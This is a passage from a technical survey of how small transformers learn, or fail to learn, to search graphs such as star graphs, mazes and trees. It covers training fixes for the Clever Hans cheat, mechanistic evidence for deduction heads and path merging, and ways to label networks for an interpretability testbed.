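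**Held-out shapes.** Testing on new graphs from the training distribution can't reveal a shortcut that works throughout that distribution. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes and counted a graph as solved only if the network correctly judged whether each pair of nodes was connected by a path. The networks solved almost all new random graphs, but almost none that consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate cliques of ten, in which every node is linked to every other node in its clique. A rule based on the number of edges at each node would fail on both shapes, because it would treat nodes in the same chain as unconnected when they have few edges and nodes in different cliques as connected when they have many.

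The obvious way to change a maze's shape is to enlarge the grid, but the training data must then include the coordinate tokens for the extra cells. Spies and colleagues trained networks on 5×5 and 6×6 mazes placed within a 7×7 grid. Training therefore covered every coordinate token, so errors on the full 7×7 test mazes could not be due simply to unfamiliar tokens.

*A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes maze-dataset, a library used in much of the maze work and written to make distribution shifts easy to study. The library can build mazes in several ways, including randomised depth-first search, which by default produces a maze without cycles. Another method, percolation, opens each possible connection with a fixed probability, and applying it to a depth-first maze creates cycles. The library can convert a maze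 to an image or to a list of tokens with the connections in random order. It stores the generation settings with the mazes, so other researchers can see exactly what a network trained on.

The choice of method affects what the network has to do. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) compares depth-first mazes from this source with a second collection, whose paths were found by the search algorithm A*. The depth-first mazes have longer paths, and only one route avoids backtracking. In mazes with cycles, two routes can be equally short. Ivanitskiy and colleagues warn that their solver has no preference between them, so a test that compares the network's path with the stored one may reject a correct answer. A better test would check that the path is valid and as short as the stored one.

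The library can also filter mazes by path length, distance between start and target, and similarity to other mazes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues say that exact duplicates are rare in practice, but this can't be true for the smallest grids. Only 192 mazes without cycles fill a 3×3 grid, so a large collection of them will consist mostly of repeats.

**Graphs worded as proofs.** Saparov and colleagues also replaced each edge with a conditional sentence. The start becomes a given fact, the goal becomes the statement to prove, and the network has to supply the next step of the proof. In their example, Alice is a mammal, and the task is to prove that she can shiver. The rules are that mammals have fur and are warm-blooded, that anything with fur sheds, and that anything warm-blooded can shiver. The right next step is that Alice is warm-blooded, because having fur leads only to shedding.

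The training sentences use invented words such as "wumpus" and "vumpus" in place of real ones such as "mammal". Small transformers trained on these sentences behaved much like those trained on symbols, and the task also became harder for them as the graphs grew. Invented words would be even more useful for testing a pretrained language model, which may have already learned that mammals are warm-blooded and could use that to pick the right step without following the rules in the prompt.

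## Train the network so that it has to learn the planning step

Small transformers trained on star graphs have repeatedly fitted their training data perfectly and then guessed the first step on every new graph. The task had no shortcut for that step, but the way training presented the answers kept the networks from learning to plan it.

### The Clever Hans cheat

Suppose that the training answer for the two-arm graph is the whole path A, B, C. In standard training, known as teacher forcing, the network predicts each token of the answer with the correct earlier tokens in its input, whatever it would have written itself. Its loss on this example is

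$$-\log p(A \mid G, S) \;-\; \log p(B \mid G, S, A) \;-\; \log p(C \mid G, S, A, B)$$

where $G$ stands for the edge list and the goal. Once the network can look up the edge that leaves the previous node, the last two terms are close to zero, while the first stays at about ln 2 for as long as the network guesses between A and D. Only one token in each answer still rewards planning.

Predicting the other tokens could have helped the network learn to find A. If A were missing from the input, the network would have to find B by looking up the edge that ends in C, which is half the work of finding A. Because A is in the input, the network is never trained to do that lookup.

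Bachmann and Nagarajan named this use of the previous answer token the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his coach's involuntary cues. They distinguish it from the more familiar problem of small errors adding up as a model generates its answer. A model with that problem may still be able to predict the right next step, so a program that checks its output and backtracks could correct the errors. A network that has learned only the cheat goes wrong at the first node, and such a program can't fix this because the network hasn't learned to plan the path.

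They trained each network on 200,000 star graphs of a single size. The networks were a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture. Almost all the networks fitted the training data, but on new graphs they found the right path about as often as they would have by choosing an arm at random.

To test their explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained networks a random neighbour of the start as the first node. In the two-arm graph with goal C, this could be D. The networks then followed the given arm almost every time, even when it led away from the goal, which shows that they had learned to look up single edges. When the networks had to choose the first node themselves, they were right only about as often as chance, and this is the evidence against planning. Following the wrong arm isn't, because even a network that searches perfectly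 could only go from D to E and F.

Networks trained to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, solved the task even when trained from scratch. Each node then takes a single lookup to find, so this version removes the planning step instead of teaching it. In "teacherless" training, Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the original order but replaced the answer tokens in the input with dummy tokens, so that the network had to work out the whole path from the graph and the goal. Most networks couldn't fit even the training data this way. On some easier graphs, though, networks also solved new examples. In the case shown in detail, they learned the later nodes of the path before the earlier ones, as one would expect if the network learns to step back from the goal.

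Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that one token is not enough to teach the planning step because the network must get a whole chain of lookups right at once. If there are $|\mathcal{C}|$ candidate operations for each step and the chain has $l$ steps, there are $|\mathcal{C}|^l$ possible chains. With ten candidates, two steps give 100 chains and five steps give 100,000. A chain with one wrong step ends at an arbitrary node, so getting the other steps right does not lower the loss. The argument is informal, and they note that the search becomes much easier if the network is biased toward repeating the same operation at every step, or if the path is very short.

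### Is the cheat really to blame?

Frydenlund has published two replies. The earlier one, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, begins with a control that trains the network to output only the first node, which leaves nothing to cheat on. If the cheat itself gets in the way, this network should do better, but none of the 44 runs succeeded. Bachmann and Nagarajan got the same result and clarified that, in their view, the cheat uses up the supervision in the later tokens rather than interfering with the first one directly. This does not explain why the first node is so hard to learn from the goal alone.

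Overfitting is part of the answer. With 100 possible node names and two arms of four edges, there are more than $10^{18}$ combinations of graph and goal. A training set of two million will almost never contain the same graph with two different goals, so the network can learn accidental links between node names and answers. To prevent this, Frydenlund put copies of each graph with different goals in the same batch. A two-arm graph, for example, would appear once with goal C and once with goal F. This reduced the overfitting, but networks that process tokens from left to right still failed when the edges were shuffled. A network in which every position can attend to every other did much better. With extra layers, it succeeded in all runs with two, three or five arms and in 91% of runs with four.

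The order of the prompt also matters. When the goal follows the edge list, a left-to-right network has to process every edge before it receives the goal. In an easier version of the task that kept each arm's edges together, moving the goal and start to the front raised the success rate with five arms from 9% to 100%. It made no difference when the edges were shuffled. The paper also proves that a left-to-right transformer can represent a solution to the shuffled task, so the failure is in learning one.

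In the second reply, Frydenlund got left-to-right networks to learn it. His diagnosis is that the task gives the network too much help of the wrong kind, which deprives it of easier versions of the planning problem. He trained eight-layer networks with the goal at the front and new graphs throughout. The original task remained unlearnable even on his smallest graphs, but several small changes made it learnable:

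| Change to training | What it adds in the two-arm graph with goal C |
|---|---|
| Hide or replace some answer tokens in the input | B has to be found without seeing A, by one step back from C |
| Make the network rank all the coming nodes | At S, the network must score A above B, B above C, and all three above the other arm |
| Use nodes partway along the arm as goals | With goal B, the first step is only one lookup away |
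| Mix arms of different lengths | Short arms teach the lookups that long arms repeat |
| Train on trees that split on the way to the goal | Later steps also require a choice between branches |

The third and fourth changes leave the cheat fully available, yet the networks still learn to plan. Training on the first node alone removes the cheat, but the networks fail. These results favour Frydenlund's account, in which learning to plan depends on whether the training data contain intermediate problems, and the cheat does harm mainly by depriving the networks of the ones that a whole path would otherwise supply.

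In one set of experiments, Frydenlund had the network write down the first and last node of every arm, in pairs, before giving its answer. Only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. The networks learned to list the right nodes but couldn't match each first node to its last node, even though matching them doesn't require choosing an arm. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing the arm, and questions whether the task is about planning. But reconstructing an arm before taking the first step is search in the broad sense.

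None of the fixes worked well as the arms became longer or more numerous. Their success also depends on details that have little to do with planning. Using nodes partway along the arm as goals worked in Frydenlund's setting, but only 3 of 20 runs succeeded in a setting close to the original, with a fixed dataset and the goal placed after the graph. Other researchers had already reported that the same idea failed. When so few runs succeed, researchers can learn very little from a single failed run.

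### Predicting more than the next token

Another way to supply intermediate problems is to ask for several tokens at once. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, put several output heads on one shared network, each of which predicts a different future token. With two heads, the loss at S in the two-arm graph becomes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log p_1(A \mid G, S) + \log p_2(B \mid G, S)\right]$$

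so the network must predict B without having seen A. After training, only the first head is used to write the answer, one token at a time as usual.

On stars with two arms of four edges, networks trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they had. With a second head to predict one extra token, and 500,000 examples, accuracy reached 100%. One extra token may be enough because the second node on a four-edge arm is two steps back from the goal, the same distance as the first node on a three-edge arm, and there is separate evidence that networks can learn to work back two steps without help.

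Huang and colleagues tested whether multi-token prediction helps only by blocking the cheat. They built binary trees that branch at every node along the path, so that the previous node no longer determines the next. On these trees, next-token training began to work and improved with more data, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially with little data or small networks. They caution that a large network with enough data might memorise the possible trees.

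They also work out a mechanism for a simplified two-layer transformer on graphs whose arms have two edges. Suppose the arms are S → A → B and S → D → E, the goal is B, and the prompt ends with the goal followed by the start. The network finds A by the same two-layer copying that can look up any edge. In the first layer, every position copies the token just before it, so the B in the edge A → B receives A, and the final position receives the goal B. In the second layer, the final position attends to the B in the edge list, not the B that states the goal, and copies the A stored there.

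Next-token training could in principle find this solution, but the gradients lead away from it. At the start of training, the second layer attends evenly to all positions, and the first layer receives gradients only through the second layer. The answer A appears somewhere in the edge list but never directly before the final position, so training weakens the attention to the previous position that the solution needs. The second head's target is B, which always comes directly before the final position, and in the simplified model this head reads the first layer's output directly. The first layer therefore learns to attend to the previous position, and the second layer then has to learn only the matching.

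This is a clear account of one lookup, but it doesn't explain how a network learns a chain of them. The proof also relies on the order of the prompt, on a head that reads the first layer directly, and on training the layers one after the other. Huang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a standard eight-layer network on stars with five arms of four edges. The network trained on next-token prediction got 97% of the training examples right but only 20% of the test examples, and it attended mainly to the start. With three heads, accuracy was 100% and attention in the third and fourth layers went mainly to the goal. That fits a backward search, but a forward search would also need to attend to the goal when it checks which arm has reached it.

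Some researchers train networks to predict internal states instead of tokens. Frydenlund describes a method by Yin and colleagues, who compress the coming tokens into a vector and train the language model to predict it. A much simpler baseline, in which the model predicts the nodes on the path as an unordered set, did nearly as well and solved the star task in most cases. Xu and colleagues mention a more recent variant by Teoh and colleagues, in which the network learns to predict latent states. They object that such methods build in knowledge of the computation to be learned, so they can't show whether a network would discover it under ordinary training. That objection is fair for studying what language models learn by themselves, but someone building a testbed can use any training that produces a network that searches.

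### One depth at a time

Xu and colleagues went back to the plainest version of the problem. They trained left-to-right transformers from scratch to output only the first node, with 100,000 training graphs and one combination of arm length and number of arms per network. The default network has eight layers, one attention head per layer and 1.6 million parameters. They score it by its skill, the rescaled accuracy on which guessing counts as 0:

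$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $k$ is the number of arms.

| Number of arms | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, arms of three edges | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| Skill, arms of four edges | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.07 |

On graphs with up to five arms, the network is perfect when each arm has three edges but performs at chance when each has four. Xu and colleagues tried up to 32 layers, eight heads and four times the width, but no variant learned four-edge arms, and some of the larger ones did worse on three-edge arms.

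Xu et al.'s success with three-edge arms hardly conflicts with earlier reports of complete failure, though they present it as a contradiction. The shortest arms in Bachmann and Nagarajan's and Frydenlund's experiments had four edges, and Xu et al.'s networks also fail at that length. Frydenlund's baseline failed even when trained on a constant supply of new graphs, so the small training set is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the failures.

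The training curves show two stages. First the network learns to name some neighbour of the start, which brings its accuracy on new graphs up to $1/k$. Then either accuracy jumps to nearly 100%, or the network begins to memorise the training graphs, in which case its training loss keeps falling while its loss on new graphs rises and its accuracy on them stays at $1/k$. With ten arms the network doesn't complete the first stage, since its skill of −0.04 corresponds to an accuracy of 6.4%, below the 10% expected from picking a neighbour at random.

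For evidence of how the successful networks work, Xu and colleagues measured where the final position directs its attention. Their backtracking ratio is

$$BR = \frac{\text{attention to edges on the correct path}}{\text{attention to all edges}}$$

summed over the layers. Attention spread evenly over the graph gives a ratio of $1/k$. The networks that failed on four-edge arms are very close to this, with 0.34 for three arms and 0.20 for five. The networks that solved three-edge arms have much higher ratios when there are three or more arms. With four or five arms, the attention maps also show an order: earlier layers attend to the goal and later ones to edges progressively nearer the start.

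With two arms, however, the ratio is about 0.5 whether the network succeeds or fails, so it is no use on that graph. Xu and colleagues suggest that a successful network can follow either arm and, if it doesn't lead to the goal, choose the other by elimination. The ratio also counts only attention from the final position, so it would miss much of the search in a network that joined edges together at their own positions in the list and used the result at the end. A high ratio is a good reason to look for backward chaining, but a ground-truth label needs an intervention such as activation patching.

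### Able to search but unable to discover how

These networks fail at four edges, while those trained by Saparov and colleagues handle lookaheads of up to 20. Xu and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing between being able to carry out a strategy and being able to discover it. Saparov and colleagues' balanced training data contained every lookahead from 1 upwards, so a network could learn one lookup from the easiest graphs and then extend it by repeating the same operation for each extra edge. A network trained only on four-edge arms has to discover the whole chain at once.

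Xu and colleagues trained the small network to write out the path from the goal back to the first node, then removed the written steps one at a time, beginning at the goal, until it gave only the first node. It then solved two-arm graphs with arms of up to six edges in a single forward pass. The network could therefore carry out a search that it couldn't discover from the answers alone. On graphs with three or more arms, it still solved only arms of up to three edges. They attribute this to the network's limited capacity, but the gradual removal of steps could also have failed for other reasons. They also report a similar gap between the searches large language models can discover and those they can execute.

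Saparov's networks differ from Xu's in two ways, either of which could account for some of the gap. Saparov's could attend in both directions and trained on far more graphs, whereas Xu's processed their input from left to right and trained on the same 100,000 graphs for up to 500 passes. Frydenlund's experiments with mixed arm lengths are better evidence than this comparison, because his networks also processed their input from left to right and their baseline fails on arms of a single length. Mixing the lengths made the task learnable, but only on small graphs.

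### Choices for a testbed, and signs of failure

The best default is to mix lookaheads from 1 upwards and train the network to predict only the first node. This leaves the loss and the input format unchanged and gives the network the easier problems it needs. A researcher who wants the network to output whole paths should keep the mixture and hide some of the answer tokens during training. In either case, it makes sense to include several goals for the same graph and to train at least five networks from different random initializations.

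If the network reads from left to right, the researcher also has to decide where to put the goal. Putting it before the edge list lets the network use it while processing the edges, which may help it learn. The network is easier to analyse if the goal comes after the edge list, because a search that starts from the goal can then take place only after the list.

Reversed paths and written-out backtracking are easy to learn, but they don't produce a network that searches within one forward pass. They are suitable only as a first stage, after which the researcher removes the written steps and checks that the network still succeeds.

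| What the researcher sees on new graphs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| First-step accuracy below $1/k$ | The network hasn't learned to name a neighbour of the start |
| First-step accuracy near $1/k$, later nodes almost always right | The network looks up single edges and guesses the arm |
| First-step accuracy near $1/k$, training loss falling, loss on new graphs rising | The network is memorising its training graphs |
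| Same answer when the goal moves to another arm | The network ignores the goal |
| High accuracy on short arms, $1/k$ on long ones | The network has learned a search of limited depth, or a shortcut that works only on short arms |

A run at chance accuracy, $1/k$, may still solve the task later, because accuracy can jump suddenly. Bachmann and Nagarajan continued some runs for 500 passes through the data to rule out a late jump. Frydenlund separately counts runs that end more than ten percentage points above chance, since these have begun to identify the right arm and would probably have solved the task with more training.

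## Recover the algorithm in trees: stepping back from the goal

To give a network that solves unseen graphs a ground-truth label, someone still has to find out how it solves them. Brinkmann and colleagues did this layer by layer for their network trained on trees, which steps backward from the goal, joins stretches of path and applies a rule about leaves.

The network reads from left to right and has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. It was trained on 150,000 random 16-node binary trees, in which no node has more than two children. It then wrote the whole path without a mistake on 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

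In the prompt, each edge takes up three tokens: its source, its target and a separator. The 15 edges of a tree therefore fill the first 45 positions, and the goal always comes next, followed by a colon and the root. Each node has two tokens, one for when it is the source of an edge and one for when it is the target. This probably makes the task easier, because the network can look up the edge that enters a node without confusing it with an edge that leaves that node.

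The analysis covers only lists in backward order, with the edges furthest from the root first. In that order, the two-arm graph with goal C reads

B→C, E→F, A→B, D→E, S→A, S→D | C : S

and the network has to predict A at the last position, which holds S.

### One layer to store the edges, then one layer per step

| Layer | What happens in the two-arm graph |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each target position copies the source just before it, so the C in B→C now also holds B. The last position copies the goal, C. |
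| 2 | The last position finds the edge that ends in C and copies B. |
| 3 | It finds the edge that ends in B and copies A. |
| 4 | It finds the edge that ends in A and copies S, the current node. |
| 5 and 6 | The climb has ended. |

Brinkmann and colleagues call the attention heads that step back from the goal, from layer 2 onwards, **deduction heads**. If the edge A→B appears in the list and the last position holds B, a deduction head copies A to the last position. An induction head works in the opposite direction. If A was followed by B earlier in the sequence, it predicts B when A appears again.

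The first layer only retrieves the goal, so a network with $n$ layers can climb at most $n-1$ edges, which is five here. After the network outputs A, it runs again with A as the current node and starts a new climb from C. The one-layer network that Yang and colleagues study makes the same climb without this limit, because it outputs each node before finding the next and so uses one forward pass per edge instead of one layer.

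After the fourth layer, the last position holds C, B, A and S, and the network still has to output A instead of B or C. How it does so is less clear. Brinkmann and colleagues observe that when the root is four edges from the goal, the head in the sixth layer no longer acts as a deduction head, so something stops the climb. In *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, a hackathon report that preceded the full study, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) guess that the MLPs determine when to stop, but do not test this. They had noticed that at positions close to the end of the path, the heads attend to the position itself instead of to another edge.

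### Evidence for the climb

The evidence for the first layer comes from probes, weights and patching. Brinkmann and colleagues trained linear probes on 8,000 examples and tested them on another 8,000. They scored the probes by F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect probe.

| What the probe has to name | Position it reads | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
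| The whole edge | Target of the edge | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| The whole edge | Source of the edge | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| The goal | Nodes on the path | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The score at the source position is low, as expected, because the source comes before the target and can't receive information from it. The scores before layer 1 serve as a baseline and show that the probes aren't simply reading the input tokens or relying on what they memorised in training. They don't show that the network uses the copied information. For the goal, Sheshadri and colleagues provide some evidence that it does, from a network of the same design. Patching the goal's position before the first layer strongly affected the choice at the first fork where the two paths part. Patching it after that layer had little effect, because the network had already copied the goal to where it was needed.

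The weights show how the first head knows where to look. Brinkmann and colleagues compute

$$M = W_P \, W_{QK} \, W_P^{\top}$$

where $W_P$ contains the vectors that encode the positions and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. A large entry in $M$ means that one position attends strongly to another, whatever tokens they hold. Each target position attends most to the position just before it, while every position after the goal attends to position 45, where the goal stands (counting from zero). One head therefore does both copying jobs, and it relies on fixed positions to do them. In a smaller tree, the goal would come earlier in the prompt, and this head would presumably fetch the wrong token. If the network failed on smaller trees, that would say little about whether it searches.

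A similar calculation for layer 2 shows that the copied goal matches the target token with the same name. Brinkmann and colleagues classify this as "K-composition", in which a head's keys depend on the output of an earlier head. This seems to be a mistake, because the head they describe finds an edge by the target's own name, so its keys don't depend on layer 1. Instead, layer 1 supplies the copied goal for the head's query and the copied source for its value. A program that finds deduction heads from the weights would have to look for these two links.

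Beyond layer 2, the MLPs between the heads make this kind of calculation intractable, so the evidence for the later layers comes from causal scrubbing. The hypothesis is that the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node $\ell-1$ edges above the goal. To test it for layer 3 in the two-arm graph, one would take the layer-3 head's output from another tree in which A is also two edges above the goal, and insert it into the run on the two-arm graph. The other tree can otherwise be completely different. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should hardly change.

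Brinkmann and colleagues recovered close to 100% of the network's performance in this way on paths of up to five edges. The vocabulary has 35 tokens, so a network that merely guessed between two children would already recover about 80%:

$$1 - \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 35} \approx 0.80$$

A result close to 100% still rules out guessing. Because path lengths vary in these trees, the test can also distinguish a head that steps back a fixed number of edges from one that identifies the correct first step.

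On paths of more than five edges, the first four heads still largely behave as hypothesized, but the last two do not. Swapping the outputs of those two makes the network give wrong answers with high confidence. Paths of six edges are a borderline case because the head in the sixth layer could in principle write the node five edges above the goal, which is the correct first step, but in the experiments the simple climb reached its limit at five edges.

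### Idle positions that climb from other nodes

Suppose the first arm of the two-arm graph continues beyond C:

S → A → B → C → G → H → I → J

With J as the goal, the last position holds J, I, H and G after four layers. Two more layers would reach only B, which is one edge short of the correct first step.

The network gets around this by using positions that are otherwise unused. These hold either a separator, such as a comma, or a source token whose content the first layer has already copied to the target. Brinkmann and colleagues call them **register tokens**. In the first layer, a register copies some node from the edge list, and the deduction heads then climb from that node just as they climb from the goal at the last position. If a register starts from G, it holds G, C, B and A after four layers. The last position also holds G, so in the fifth layer it can copy the register's stretch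 of the path and obtain A. This step, called path merging, lets the network move up several edges in a single layer.

The registers start climbing before the network processes the goal, so their starting nodes can't depend on it. Brinkmann and colleagues looked at 1,000 trees and found that each register position tends to start from a particular node. Position 36, for example, starts from the node named 6 most of the time. It starts from another node if 6 is a leaf, and so never appears as a source, or if 6 has not yet appeared in the list. The network's weights partly explain this pattern, because the vector for a register's position matches the vector for a particular source token. The node named 6 can be anywhere in a random tree, so whether a register's stretch fills the gap is partly luck. Having several registers in parallel improves the odds.

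In the examples Brinkmann and colleagues show, the registers are all between positions 36 and 45, at or near the end of the edge list. This makes sense for lists in backward order, because a register can use only edges that come before it, and the edges near the root, which a long climb needs, come last.

The evidence for merging is good but weaker than the evidence for the simple climb. A linear probe on the registers after layer 4 recovered the expected stretches with an F1 score of 92.82 out of 100. Brinkmann and colleagues derived the expected stretches from the network's attention patterns, so the probe tests whether the registers contain the information the heads attended to. The researchers report no score for an earlier layer to serve as a baseline like the one for the edges.

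Brinkmann and colleagues also patched the registers after layer 4 with activations from another tree, in ten runs of 1,000 samples each. They tested only nodes with more than one child, where the network has to choose a branch. The patch had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a large effect beyond that. This is what one would expect if the network needs the registers only when the simple climb falls short. But the patch replaces everything at those positions, so it can't show by itself that the effect comes from the stretches. They conclude that the stretches contribute to the answer on long paths but do not fully determine it.

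### The rule about leaves

The heads in layers 5 and 6 also apply a rule that doesn't depend on the goal. They attend to the target of every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its target and raises the logit of its source, and each node already on the path lowers its own logit.

If every contribution counted as one point, A and D would each score +1 at S in the original two-arm graph, because each is the source of an edge and the heads skip the edges that lead to them. B and E would score 0, since each is a source once and a target once. C and F would score −1, since they are only targets. The rule would therefore favour A and D equally, but if D were a leaf, its score would be 0 and the rule would favour A.

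Probes show the information arriving in the last two layers:

| What the probe has to name | After layer 4 | After layer 5 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children of the current node | 0.00 | 47.88 | 98.20 |
| Which of them are leaves | 0.00 | 49.71 | 95.76 |

These are again F1 scores out of 100. Together with the weights, they are good evidence that the rule exists. It is harder to tell how much the network's performance depends on it. To find out, Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the causal scrubbing but left unchanged whatever the last two heads read from the target positions and the registers. The network kept most of its performance on paths of every length, which shows that the last two heads depend little on the rest of the prompt. But the experiment leaves intact the contributions that merging and the leaf rule are meant to explain, so it doesn't test whether they describe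 those contributions correctly.

The last two heads can climb the tree when the goal is close, fetch stretches of path from the registers when it is further away, and apply the leaf rule. Because the same heads can do all three, labelling each head as "search" or "heuristic" would work no better than labelling the whole network.

### Gaps in the account

*Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024) reviews this study alongside two others. Prakash objects that Brinkmann and colleagues tested the parts of the mechanism separately but never tested the whole. The review also describes what such a test might look like. Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small works out which of two people in a sentence receives something, and found that the heads they had identified recovered 87% of the model's performance by themselves. A comparable test on the tree network would keep only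 the edge copying, the climb, the merging and the leaf rule, and measure how many paths the network still got right.

The objection seems fair, especially for long paths, where several mechanisms can support the same answer and separate tests can miss how they interact. The objection matters less for paths of up to five edges, where one simple hypothesis predicts what every head does.

Edge order is a larger gap. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the target positions in the edge list also climb when the order allows it. If A→B comes before B→C, the position of C can look up B and fetch A before the network has read the goal. In a list that runs from the root downwards, C's position could collect the whole path back to S. The last position might then need only one copy from it, so the five-edge limit may not apply to such lists. Brinkmann and colleagues mention preliminary signs that the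 network uses similar mechanisms on other orders, with minor variations such as different registers. The network was trained on shuffled lists, which have some edges in each order.

The account also describes a single trained network. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a finding by Zhong and colleagues that small changes in the training settings or starting weights can lead to qualitatively different algorithms. Brinkmann's team trained several other networks of the same size and, after looking at their attention patterns, suspects that they learned something like registers, though not in exactly the same way. A researcher who retrains the network from the published recipe therefore can't assume that the account fits the new network.

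Some evidence suggests that the climb is not limited to trees. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a network with four heads per layer on graphs in which every node can reach every other. Its first three layers contained heads that seemed to copy the goal and then step back one and two edges from it. They inferred this from attention patterns, which are weaker evidence than the interventions on the tree network.

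### Labelling a network that both searches and guesses

For lists in backward order, the distance from the current node to the goal is the best basis for a label. The length of the whole path is a poor one because the network gets closer to the goal as it writes, so a single answer can begin with a guess and end with a search. On a path of nine edges, for example, the network may have to rely on the registers or the leaf rule for its first choices. After four steps, the goal is five edges away and the network can use the simple climb.

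When the current node has two children and the goal is at most five edges away, there is good evidence for calling what the network does "search", limited to five edges. It's best to leave out nodes with only one child, because the network has no choice to make there.

Longer distances need a separate test for each input, because the published results are averages over many trees. One option is to stop the last position from attending to the registers in the last two layers, as Brinkmann and colleagues did to find which registers mattered in their examples. If a correct answer becomes wrong, the network probably relied on a merged path, and the label can be "search". If the answer stays correct, the researcher can check from the tree whether the leaf rule alone would have favoured the same child. If so, "heuristic" is a plausible label, though the simple climb may also have contributed, particularly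 at six edges. Inputs that fit neither label should stay unlabelled.

This procedure would be circular for a detector that itself works by blocking attention to the registers. A detector that compares two runs on the same tree with different goals would miss the part that registers in the edge list play in the search, because they come before the goal and so have the same activations in both runs.

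## Recover the algorithm in directed graphs: merging reachable sets

The tree network climbs one edge per layer, so its six layers reach at most five edges unless a register holds the missing part of the path. Saparov and colleagues' network for directed graphs also has six layers, yet it answers 97% of questions correctly at a lookahead of 20. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, they attribute this to path merging, which they argue happens at every node in every layer. The tree network merges paths only to fill a gap.

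### How the sets grow

At each position in the prompt that holds a node, the network stores the set of nodes reachable from that node. At first, this is just the node itself. In every layer, the position finds a node at the far edge of its set, copies that node's set and adds it to its own. On a chain of nine nodes, 1 → 2 → … → 9, the sets grow as follows if every merge is as large as possible:

| | Node 1 holds | Node 2 holds | Node 3 holds | Node 5 holds |
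|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| After layer 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| After layer 2 | 1–3 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 5–7 |
| After layer 3 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 | 5–9 |
| After layer 4 | 1–9 | 2–9 | 3–9 | 5–9 |

In layer 3, node 1 holds {1, 2, 3} and copies {3, 4, 5} from node 3. In layer 4, it copies {5, 6, 7, 8, 9} from node 5, which includes the end of the chain. After $n$ layers, a node's set includes nodes up to $2^{n-1}$ edges away. A network that followed one edge per layer would need eight layers for the same chain.

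The merges can also be smaller. Most nodes appear at more than one position in the edge list (node 3 is in both 2→3 and 3→4), and one position may hold a smaller set than another. Suppose that, from layer 3 onwards, node 1 always copies from a position that is one merge behind:

| Layer | Node 1 copies | Node 1 then holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2} from node 2 | 1–2 |
| 2 | {2, 3} from node 2 | 1–3 |
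| 3 | {3, 4} from node 3, which holds {3, 4, 5} elsewhere | 1–4 |
| 4 | {4, 5, 6} from node 4, which holds {4, 5, 6, 7} elsewhere | 1–6 |
| 5 | {6, 7, 8, 9} from node 6 | 1–9 |

This takes one more layer but gives the same answer, so the larger merges offer no advantage in a network with a spare layer.

The scheme also works in reverse, with each position storing the nodes that lead to it. In the two-arm graph with goal C, C's set would grow to {B, C} and then to {A, B, C}, which contains A but not D. The extra edge X→B forces a backward climb to choose between two predecessors, but it does little harm here. It would add X to C's set, but X isn't a neighbour of S.

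Theoretical work shows that a transformer can expand its reach this quickly, but not that training will find the necessary weights. Ma and Sojoudi build a network whose first layer stores the edges, whose second collects each node's direct successors and whose last chooses the move. Only the layers in between double the reach. A node with several successors adds all their sets together at once, so the method also works when paths branch. With six layers, the construction reaches nine edges ahead, less than half as far as Saparov's trained network, so it isn't an upper limit on what a network of that depth can do.

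*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) constructs a transformer that computes reachability between all pairs of nodes, using two layers for each doubling. One layer checks every midpoint for every pair, and the next records whether any midpoint connects them. This requires $n^3$ extra positions for $n$ nodes, or 68,921 for a graph with 41 nodes, whereas Saparov's networks have 128 positions in total. For their undirected task, Ye and colleagues define the capacity of an $L$-layer network as $3^L$ steps, which triples with each layer. A detector that tests only for exact doubling of the reach would therefore be too narrow.

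### Extracting the computation from a trained network

Saparov and colleagues used an automated procedure to find out what their networks had learned. It reconstructs, one input at a time, how information moves through the network. The procedure examines individual attention entries, where each entry is the weight a receiving position places on a sending position.

1. Run the network normally and save its activations, attention weights and logits.
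2. In the last layer, go through the attention entries of the last position one by one. Set the entry to 0 and recompute the output. Then, separately, raise it to the largest weight in its row, rescale the row and recompute. Mark the entry as important if either change lowers the logit of the network's original answer by more than $\alpha = 0.4$.
3. Make the same two changes to every entry in the earlier layers. Mark an entry if the logit falls by more than $\alpha$, or if the logarithm of an important last-layer weight changes by more than $\sqrt{d}/\kappa_1$, where $d$ is the model dimension (the length of the network's vectors) and $\kappa_1 = 20$.
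4. For each marked entry, find out which parts of the input it depends on. Replace one node's name with a name that the graph doesn't use, or set the encoding of one position to zero. Run the network again with the attention weights of earlier layers frozen, and recompute the match between query and key, changing only one of them at a time. If the match changes by more than $\sqrt{d}/\kappa_2$, with $\kappa_2 = 10$, the position on that side contains the altered information and the entry uses it.
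5. Starting from the first layer, where each position contains only its own token and location, keep an entry only if the layers below can account for everything it depends on. Then work back from the output and drop every entry that doesn't contribute to it. What remains is a computation graph for this input.
6. Keep the entries that merge sets, and those that copy from a node reachable from the start or the goal. Discard the others. Count the input as explained only if, for every node on the correct path, an unbroken series of merges leads from its token in the first layer to the last position in the last layer.

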